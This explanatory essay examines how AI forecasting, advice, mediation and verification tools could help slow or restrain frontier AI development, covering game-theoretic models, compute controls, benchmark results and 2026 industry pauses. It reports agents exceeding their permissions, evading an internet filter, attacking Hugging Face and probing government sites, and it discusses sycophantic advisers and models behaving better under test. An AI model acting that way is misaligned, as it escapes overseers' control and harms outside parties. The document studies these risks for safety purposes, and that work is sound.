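# How AI systems could help to restrain AI development: caution, negotiation, monitoring, enforcement and public attitudes

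## What restraint on AI development involves and where AI systems could help

Restraint on AI development, or capability restraint, means slowing, steering or stopping work on more capable AI systems when safety requires it. A developer can postpone or cap a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model acquires its abilities. It can hold back research that would make the next run more productive, such as work on better training algorithms. It can also withhold a finished model or release it to only a few customers. Governments can restrict the specialised chips that large training runs need, through export controls or limits on the size of data centres. The restraint may come from one company, an industry acting together, a state that regulates the companies on its territory, or several states under a treaty.

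Most of the argument for restraint rests on the risk that people might lose control of AI by building systems that pursue goals nobody intended and that nobody can stop. Someone who thinks this risk is negligible will see little reason for restraint, though other dangers, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, can also be reasons for it.

### Three security factors

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) places restraint within a simple model of AI safety. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but writes for himself. In his model, a developer's capability frontier is the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range extends to the most powerful systems it could build and deploy safely. Three "security factors" help keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, for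 instance through research on shaping an AI system's motivations. Risk evaluation locates the frontier and the range through tests for dangerous capabilities and forecasts of what the next training run will produce. Capability restraint keeps a developer from building or deploying systems beyond its current safety range.

He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), a weak flashlight (risk evaluation) and the ability to stand still until they have cleared the way (restraint). Standing still does little good if they have no lamp, and they need the flashlight to know when to do it.

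Safety work needs the time that restraint provides because it has to finish before the next generation of systems arrives. If researchers need a year to learn how to make a system safe, and competitors build it in six months, the system will exist six months before researchers know how to make it safe. AI systems could do much of that research and shorten the year, but as Carlsmith points out in a later essay on restraint, how much time they have still matters.

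Carlsmith also takes up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that delay has a downside: if safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would greatly lengthen human lives, then people die in every year of waiting whom it might have saved. In reply, Carlsmith notes that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would abolish both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or individual deaths. He finds a cut of that size easy to believe for each of the first few years of delay, but much less so if delay lasts decades. The inputs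 are rough, and the most important one, how quickly safety research lowers the risk, is a guess.

### One developer or many

A developer can restrain itself without anyone else's consent. If it leads its rivals, it can "burn" the lead by using the time for safety work without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei added that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By his figures, six weeks would use up a good part of most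 leads. A company that wanted a whole year for safety would have to drop out, and its competitors would still pose the risk it had declined to take.

Collective restraint means that several actors slow down because they agree to or because an outside authority makes them. No such authority exists between states, but Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about collective restraint within a country. Before a company takes its next dangerous step, a regulator could require it to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Regulators already do much the same for aircraft and nuclear power.

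People often describe the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too gloomy. In his illustrative example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country alone rushes to superintelligence, 60% if the rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, your country does better by rushing too, since being first lowers the risk and leaves you in charge if humanity survives. If the rival waits, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and it is hard to think of a prize worth that. "Everyone rushes" and "everyone waits" are therefore both stable, which game theorists call a stag hunt, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Waiting is no longer stable if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side will rush anyway.

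As of late 2026, the leading developers speak publicly of "pacing", the current term for deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. No binding international limit exists. The planned US–China dialogue concerns testing methods and a channel for incident alerts (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026), and the American accord deals with companies' internal controls and auditors (*US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, CNA, 2026).

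### Four roles for AI labour

AI labour is work done by AI systems that people would otherwise do, or could not do at that speed or scale. In his essay on "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith names four ways AI labour might strengthen restraint. He offers them as possibilities and gives each only a sentence or two, so the examples below illustrate his ideas and do not describe working systems.

The first item on his list is individual caution. Better forecasts and advice could show decision-makers what will happen if they go ahead. For example, before approving a training run, a company's board might ask an AI forecaster how likely the resulting model is to be able to break into a well-defended computer network, and postpone the run if the forecast was 30%.

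AI systems might also help with coordination by negotiating, finding deals that people have missed, or designing commitments that the other side can check. For example, two companies could each tell an AI mediator, in confidence, the longest pause they would accept and on what conditions. The mediator would then look for terms that both prefer to continuing to race.

His category of restricted options and enforcement covers technology and policy that take dangerous choices away. AI engineers might help to design a mechanism on the chip that records how much computation a customer has used and for what kind of job. The category also includes better export controls, cyberattacks to shut down dangerous projects and, at the extreme, military force.

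The last area is broader attitudes and incentives, meaning what voters, investors and officials think of the risk and what they reward. An AI system could help here by explaining a technical report on an incident to a legislator with no background in computing and answering as many questions as she has.

These roles differ a good deal in how much they leave to human choice. The board can ignore a forecast that gives it a reason to wait, but it has nothing to decide if a chip will not run an unapproved job. The roles therefore also differ in how much harm a faulty or untrustworthy AI system could do in them.

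### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith uses two feedback loops to explain why AI systems should help restrain AI development. In the AI capabilities loop, developers use their systems for research that produces more capable systems, which then do more of that research. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. In the AI safety loop, developers use systems that they can already use safely to work on safety research, risk evaluation and restraint. The resulting improvements make it safe to use somewhat more capable systems, which do better safety work. Carlsmith hopes that the safety loop will either outpace the capabilities loop or hold it back.

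The worry is that AI systems could speed up AI development but not the work of restraining it. If human inspectors need three months to assess a new system and one appears every year, they have time to spare. But if AI systems took over most of the research and a new system appeared every two months, the inspectors would finish assessing each system after its successor already existed. Diplomats who took two years to agree on a threshold would be even further behind.

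Carlsmith makes this argument chiefly about alignment research, the effort to give AI systems the motivations that their developers intend. It applies less to a complete halt on AI development, which does not require quick thinking because idle data centres stay idle while inspectors work. Human labour falls behind when a regime must continually judge which projects may proceed or find hidden ones, and most proposals for restraint involve at least one of these tasks.

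In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, which they believe the world still lacks.

As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a global halt, expect AI labour to remain unhelpful or unsafe until alignment research has made radical progress, and expect that progress to require people of enhanced intelligence. On that view, a long halt has to come first, and people have to bring it about largely without AI help. Carlsmith thinks giving up on AI labour now would be a serious mistake, although he grants that AI labour may be both useful and safe only within a limited range of capability.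 He also concedes in *Paths and waystations* that it is unclear how much AI labour would add if the world could already pause and lacks only the political will.

### Why compute is the usual point of control

Most proposals for limiting AI development target compute, meaning the processing power used to train and run AI systems and the chips that supply it. Carlsmith gives the main reasons. The supply chain for the most advanced chips depends on a few companies, including ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips. The chips are specialised, and developers normally gather them in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Leading training runs are also expensive. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres more easily than they can track a better algorithm, which fits on a memory stick.

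Control through compute also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the compute of a leading developer that has paused would need about 3.3 halvings to catch up, or a little over two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it would need 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow this progress, because algorithmic research uses compute for experiments, but automated research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident of restraining development for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could do so for decades.

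A regime that approves safe projects as well as stopping dangerous ones faces a further difficulty, because the safety case for a new system may contain its developer's most valuable secrets. A national regulator can keep these confidential, but an international body would employ people from rival states, and each state would expect its secrets to leak. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted verification might solve this problem but does not work out how.

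### The vocabulary of verification

Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is following agreed rules. The party being checked is called the prover, and the party checking is called the verifier. When a health inspector visits a restaurant, the restaurant is the prover and the inspector is the verifier. In a treaty between two states, each state would be both.

Verifiers of AI development often cannot be allowed to see the relevant records. Three tools from computer security could help.

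A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that yields the same one. The hash identifies the file without revealing its contents, so a developer could hand over the hash of its training records today and show the records themselves to an inspector next year. If the inspector recalculates the hash and gets the same string, nobody has altered the records in the meantime.

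A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs code the machine's operator cannot read or change. Many phones use one to check fingerprints. The stored print stays in the sealed part, and the rest of the phone receives only a yes or no.

Attestation is a signed statement of which code ran on which data. The chip signs the statement with a secret key stored inside it, and the statement normally identifies the code by its hash. An attestation is similar to a notary's certificate that a copy matches the original.

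Together, these tools would let one developer (the verifier) check a rival's training runs without seeing the records. The two agree on a program that reads training records and reports whether a run stayed under a limit. The rival (the prover) runs the program in a trusted execution environment on its own premises. The verifier receives the result with an attestation, and checks that the hash in the attestation matches that of the agreed program. The scheme works only if the records are genuine and complete, and if the chip can resist tampering by an owner who has physical possession of it and a strong motive to tamper. It also gives the verifier no information about chips that the prover never declared.

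## Forecasts and advice that could make a developer more cautious

A developer that restrains itself needs to find a reason to do so before it trains or releases a model. Carlsmith lists several kinds of AI labour that could help to supply one. AI systems could design and run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. They could also write and assess safety cases, forecast the results of a decision, and advise the people who make it. These tasks lead from evidence to a decision, and a failure in any of them can undermine that decision.

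### From a test result to a decision

Suppose a company has trained a model that can work on computer networks without supervision, and must decide whether to sell access to it. AI systems write several thousand test tasks, run the model on them and search the transcripts for signs that it went beyond its instructions. Human testers could not read that many transcripts. But the tests may not draw out all of the model's abilities, and the model may recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere.

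One AI system could draft the safety case for a model, and a second could then criticize it. The draft might claim that the company's monitoring software would stop the model from leaving its assigned network, and cite as evidence that the software caught 99 of 100 staged attempts. The critic might notice that all 100 attempts used the same method, and try others. But if the drafter and the critic are copies of one model, they may overlook the same flaw. AI drafting could also make safety cases longer and more polished without adding evidence, which would leave human reviewers worse off.

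The company then needs a forecast of what will happen if it goes ahead. An error in the forecast can reverse the decision, for instance if the forecaster puts the risk of a serious incident at 3% when it is 20%.

Finally, somebody has to act on the forecast. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay asked who does the analysis, how it reaches the people who decide, and why they would act on it. Carlsmith replied that his framework deliberately leaves these questions out. Inside a company, whether anyone acts on a forecast depends largely on procedure. A forecast might delay a launch if the board must respond to it in writing before giving approval, but not if the safety team simply files it away.

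Researchers have measured AI systems against people more thoroughly on forecasting than on any other task. Carlsmith singles forecasting out because it offers concrete, numerical feedback. Developers can train and grade a forecaster by checking its predictions against what happened.

### How an AI forecasting system works

Most AI forecasters use the same large language models as ordinary chatbots, run inside a program that guides the model through research.

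A forecasting system starts by retrieving evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how a system from Cassi, a British start-up, breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, fetches current material and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system made by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents (AI programs that each handle part of a job) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%. Its reasons included 50 years of failed vaccine research and the difficulty of getting people to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness.

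Next, the model turns the evidence into estimates. In the published prompt for its own bots, the forecasting platform Metaculus asks the model to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer before giving a probability. Metaculus also reminds the model that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Developers usually run this step several times or on several models.

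The system then combines the estimates, often by taking the median. If five runs give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the median is 7%, whereas the one high estimate raises the mean to 11.2%. Adding more forecasters helps only if they are good. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which the ten best bots combined did almost as well as Metaculus's professional human forecasters, but all 274 bots combined did much worse.

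The last step is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. If a system's 90% forecasts have come true only 80% of the time, its developer can adjust the system's later 90% forecasts downwards. To build a record quickly, start-ups give their bots snapshots of old data and ask them to forecast events whose outcomes are already known, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. They can wipe a bot's memory, change its instructions and repeat the exercise as often as they like. Such practice is worthless if the outcome leaks into the data, and it requires many past questions similar to the one the developer cares about.

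### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Here is an example with three questions that a developer might ask:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
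| Will the new model pass our hacking test? | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Will outside testers get round its safeguards within a week? | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Will a rival release a stronger model this month? | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The mean is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.163. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public test of AI forecasters, converts the score to a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after adjusting for question difficulty. Epoch AI explains that 100% on this scale is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. Without the adjustment, the forecaster in the example would get about 60%.

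### How AI forecasters compare with people

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Half its questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on events. Market questions more often require judgement about something that has not happened before.

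AI systems have quickly caught up with superforecasters. In an earlier round, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 and still trailed them (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). In April 2026, superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters, and Cassi's system had moved ahead of them on market questions. Tests of whether the systems and superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The tests did not detect a difference, but this does not show that there is none.

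Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better when they discuss questions in teams and update their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

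Another problem is that, for each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from the day it compiled the questions, ten days before forecasts are due. That price is itself a good forecast. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a forecaster who copied it would score 70.93. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system (76.6 in August) and the superforecasters (75.6) came closest to doing so. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than guessing. These models lack the leading systems' research tools, and nobody has tested the leading systems with and without the price in the same way. Still, a developer that wants to know whether its unreleased model will break out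 of a test has no market price to give its forecaster.

Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots do not see the forecasts of its professionals, the "Pros". It scores a team of the best bots against a team of Pros, and a score of zero means that they did equally well:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Did the Pros win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
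| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring result is based on 99 questions and has a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions (3.47) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple choice (−5.02), though the samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. Wilson reports that four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in summer. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI systems could overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

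On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. AI systems also came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. According to the Hindustan Times, the questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much Brent crude oil would cost. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only four months.

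On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. They are also far cheaper and faster. The Hindustan Times reports that an answer from superforecasters can cost $10,000 or more and take a week, while FutureSearch's system takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A developer could therefore get forecasts for 50 versions of a training plan when it would previously have got one for a single version.

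### From short questions to loss of control

The most important question for restraint is something like "if we train this model, will we lose control of it?" It differs in several ways from the questions that AI forecasters have been shown to answer well.

A forecast that could make a developer more cautious is likely to be conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and believe that AI systems still trail top superforecasters on conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* mentions a reply from Cassi, which says it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, but this is a vendor's opinion of its own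 product.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a developer, because it does not isolate the effect of the decision. Suppose 80% of models do well in safety tests, and each of these has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident if released. The other 20% do badly, and each has a 20% chance. The company releases every model that does well and one in ten of those that do badly. Among the models it releases, the rate of incidents is 0.012 / 0.82, or about 1.5%. If it released everything, the rate would be 4.8%. A forecaster asked "if the company releases its next model, will there be an incident?" could correctly answer 1.5%. An executive might take this as proof that the tests are unnecessary, when the rate is low only because the company uses them to hold back most of the models that do badly.

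One remedy is to ask separately about each combination of circumstances, such as release after good tests and release after bad ones. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for human forecasters but manageable for AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing how well this works in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the effect, which they can't do with a real training run.

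Forecasters have done unusually badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes in the same essay that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Some experts regard the misses as a single run of bad luck, because one surprise about AI tends to bring others. Others suspect that the forecasting method is at fault. Good forecasters start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, and the Metaculus prompt tells bots to favour the status quo. This approach works well for elections but may not suit a technology that is changing quickly. A forecaster that underestimates the next model will tend to reassure its developer when it should warn them.

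Rare events make it hard to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose a kind of accident has a 5% chance of happening in each training run, and one forecaster always says 5% while another always says 1%. Over 20 runs there is a 36% chance that no accident happens, in which case the forecaster who said 1% gets the better Brier score. It would take nearly 500 independent runs to separate the two with reasonable confidence. No developer will carry out that many frontier training runs, and after a real loss of control there might be nobody able to score the forecasts.

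Long-range forecasts pose a similar problem. Researchers rarely wait decades for a result, and the evidence on 25-year forecasts that Alexander mentions covers only human forecasters. AI systems will still produce a number for any question. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania and a Metaculus employee ask the company's Autocast tool whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Unless the catastrophe comes sooner, nobody can grade the answer until 2100.

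A developer can partly avoid this problem by breaking the large question into smaller ones that resolve soon, such as whether the next model will exceed a given score on a hacking test, or whether monitors will catch one of its agents outside its permitted network in the first month. These questions recur with every model, so a forecaster can build up a record on them. But getting from such a breach to loss of control would still involve steps that nobody has observed. If a forecaster multiplies four conditional probabilities that are each too low by a factor of two, the result is too low by a factor of 16.

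### Advice by a developer's own lights

Unlike a forecaster, an adviser also relates the likely outcomes to what the client wants. Carlsmith hopes that AI advice could help people make wiser decisions "by their own lights", meaning by their own values. A chief executive could benefit without accepting anyone else's view of AI safety. If she wants her company to survive and to avoid causing a disaster, a good adviser would point out where her plan threatens either aim.

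*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post on the blog Telling the Future, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, points out that a single probability is of little use to someone with a decision to make. Decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely, what would make it less so, and how the alternatives compare. A panel of people is usually too slow and expensive for that. An AI adviser could, for example, tell a board that delaying a launch by a month lowers the estimated risk from 8% to 3%, that most of the gain comes from one extra round of security testing, and that a second month would add little. There is some demand for this kind of work. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another forecasting start-up, supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked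 for the British government. None of this is evidence that AI advice has made an AI developer more cautious.

AI advisers may tell developers what they want to hear. Developers train language models partly on whether people approve of their answers, and the models tend to agree with whoever is asking. An executive who mentions that the launch date is fixed may get a gentler assessment of the risks than one who doesn't.

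Clients can also deliberately steer the advice. If ten runs of a forecaster range from 2% to 12%, a manager who wants to launch can forward only the 2% result. He can also reword the question until he likes the answer. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system instructed to assume rapid AI progress just raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what the assumption implies. This suggests that wording can shift the numbers without improving the reasoning behind them. A company could protect itself by committing to the wording, the system and the number of runs before anyone sees a result, and by letting its safety team ask its own questions.

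Decision-makers may also ignore good advice. A board can make it harder to do so by announcing beforehand that, say, any forecast above 10% will delay a launch. But it can still break that commitment, and some company policies allow a developer to relax its safeguards when rivals do.

Advice that helps actors "by their own lights" can also encourage racing. In Carlsmith's example of two racing countries, rushing is safer for a country that expects its rival to rush, and an honest adviser would have to say so. Better advice leads to restraint when the client is underestimating a danger to itself. If the client understands the danger but races because it expects others to, the adviser can encourage restraint only by finding a way to change that expectation.

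### What made OpenAI hold back in 2026

OpenAI held back several times in the second half of 2026, and the reported reasons show what kind of evidence persuaded it.

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 18 August, it announced that it had paused for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment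 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, stayed on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run evaded a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links it to incidents during the summer when agents probed American government websites. Both explanations involve something agents had already done.

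Of these cases, the shelved release comes closest to showing how a test can lead a developer to hold back a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but dropped the plan after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its permissions, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

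The reported reasons for these decisions are incidents, a capability assessment and test results, not forecasts or advice from AI systems. AI systems may well have helped to write the tests, grade them or search the logs, but the published accounts do not establish this. Judging by these accounts, OpenAI seems to have responded more to what its agents had done than to predictions of what they might do. This approach is risky because a system's first serious failure could be irreversible.

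Before the July evaluation, OpenAI could have asked an AI forecaster how likely it was that any of the agents would reach a computer outside the test. The outcome would have been known within days. The same question arises with every large evaluation of this kind, so a company that asked it each time would gradually learn how far to trust its forecaster's warnings, and could begin to act on them before an incident forced it to.

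## AI help in negotiating an agreement between rivals

A country that understands the danger of advanced AI may race anyway because it expects its rival to. An agreement could change that expectation, provided each side would rather comply than break the agreement and is confident that the other will comply too.

### When restraint pays

Carlsmith's example of two racing countries gives only the risks of extinction: 50% if your country alone races, 60% if only the rival does, and 10% if neither does. It does not put numbers on how good the surviving worlds would be. Suppose your country values a world order that it leads at 1, one that the rival leads at 0.2, a shared one at 0.6, and extinction at 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival shows what your country can expect:

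| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Your country races | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.29 |

Your country does best by matching the rival, but it cannot be certain what the rival will do. Let p be the probability that the rival complies. Holding back is the better choice if

0.54p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.50p + 0.29(1 − p)

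which means that p must be above 0.84. Holding back gains 0.04 if the rival complies and loses 0.21 if it cheats, so your country should hold back only if it is more than 84% sure of the rival.

Stag hunts like this one take their name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both would rather share the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner will help goes after a hare instead.

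In a prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose racing alone carried a 40% risk of extinction instead of 50%. It would then be worth 0.60, compared with 0.54 for mutual restraint, so a country would race even if it were certain that its rival was holding back. Both countries would still prefer mutual restraint to a race, which is worth 0.34, but they would need penalties for cheating as well as reassurance. With these values, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the risk from racing alone falls below 46%, so a small disagreement about the danger can decide which game a country thinks it is playing. Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, because a country that announces that its rival is bound to race gives the rival a reason to do so.

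Neither model fits a country that does not believe in the risk. It values racing alone at 1, and both mutual restraint and a race between both countries at 0.6. It gains nothing from an agreement, and a rival that knows this will race too. Better terms or stronger guarantees would not help much, because the country first has to change its mind about the danger or receive something else it wants.

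Where both sides do see the danger, negotiators can lower the threshold by finding better terms. If your country valued the shared order at 0.7 instead of 0.6, it would need to be only 62% sure that the rival would hold back. The threshold also depends on how bad a race would be. Carlsmith points out that two racing countries might fail at safety separately, so each would add to the risk. If the risks of 50% and 60% were independent, humanity would survive a race only 20% of the time. Racing against a racing rival would then be worth 0.12, and the threshold would fall to 50%. If the combined risk were above about 87%, your country would do better to hold back whatever the rival did.

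### What an AI negotiator or mediator could do

Human diplomats already do most of the work that AI systems might take over, but they have less time and can consider fewer options.

An AI system could model a rival's interests from its speeches, budgets and past treaties, and estimate which terms the rival would reject and why. A delegation could then test many proposals on the model before presenting one to the rival government.

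An AI system could also search for trades across issues. Suppose a treaty has to settle how much compute a training run may use and whether inspections are remote or on site. Each state divides 100 points between the two issues to show how much it values getting its way on each. One gives 70 to remote inspection and 30 to a low compute limit. The other gives 70 to a high limit and 30 to on-site inspection. Meeting halfway on both issues would give each state 50 points, while remote inspection with a high limit would give each 70. Two diplomats would spot this trade quickly, but ten issues with three options each make 59,049 possible packages, and a computer can score them all.

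Once the sides have a draft, AI systems could look for loopholes. If the text limits the compute for any single training run, a system might find that a state could train several smaller models and merge them, or continue training a model that it had before the treaty. The drafters could close these gaps before anyone signed. But a state that found a loophole with its own AI system might keep quiet about it.

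The mediator's job is harder to fill because both sides must trust the mediator. For example, one state might offer a pause of 6 months but be willing to accept up to 18, while the other demands 24 but would settle for 12. Their public positions are far apart, but both would accept any pause between 12 and 18 months. A mediator told both limits in confidence can propose 15 months without revealing either.

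However, the states have reasons to lie to the mediator. If the first state claims that 13 months is its limit, it will probably get a shorter pause. If both exaggerate enough, the mediator will find no overlap and the deal will fail. Governments would also hesitate to enter their real limits into a model run by a company in the rival country. They could run a model they both accept in a trusted execution environment, which would hide each side's statements from the other, but they would still have to trust the model to be neutral.

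### Experiments with AI mediators

The largest experiments on AI mediation concern political disagreement among members of the public. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. Participants in small groups privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings in a simulated election to choose a winner. The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

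To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement that their group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. In other groups, between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one. Members' views also converged in groups that used the machine, but not in groups that only exchanged opinions.

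These participants had no reason to mislead the mediator and gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas a state gives up a good deal by endorsing a treaty. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay on the Habermas Machine, notes that people have an incentive to exaggerate when a system adds up how strongly they feel. The machine reduces this incentive by using rankings, but a state could still misreport its ranking. The essay also warns that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who do not naturally write in standard English. An AI mediator between Washington and Beijing could therefore predict one side's preferences more accurately than the other's, even if nobody intended it to.

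*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) studied a more realistic conflict. Each of 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by GPT-4o. The sellers negotiated over refunds, bad reviews and apologies, and could earn up to $3 extra for a good deal. Some disputes had an AI mediator that used two versions of GPT-5, some had a human mediator, and some had none. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most.

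| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 58.0% |

Chance could easily explain the differences (p = 0.53), so the experiment does not show that AI mediation leads to more deals. But AI mediation did change how the disputes went. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI mediator's messages, as measured by another language model. The AI mediator also seemed to produce better combined outcomes for the two sides when their priorities differed most and they had more to gain from trading, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The human mediators were crowd workers with a page of instructions, and a professional diplomat would set a much higher standard.

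### AI systems that negotiate with each other

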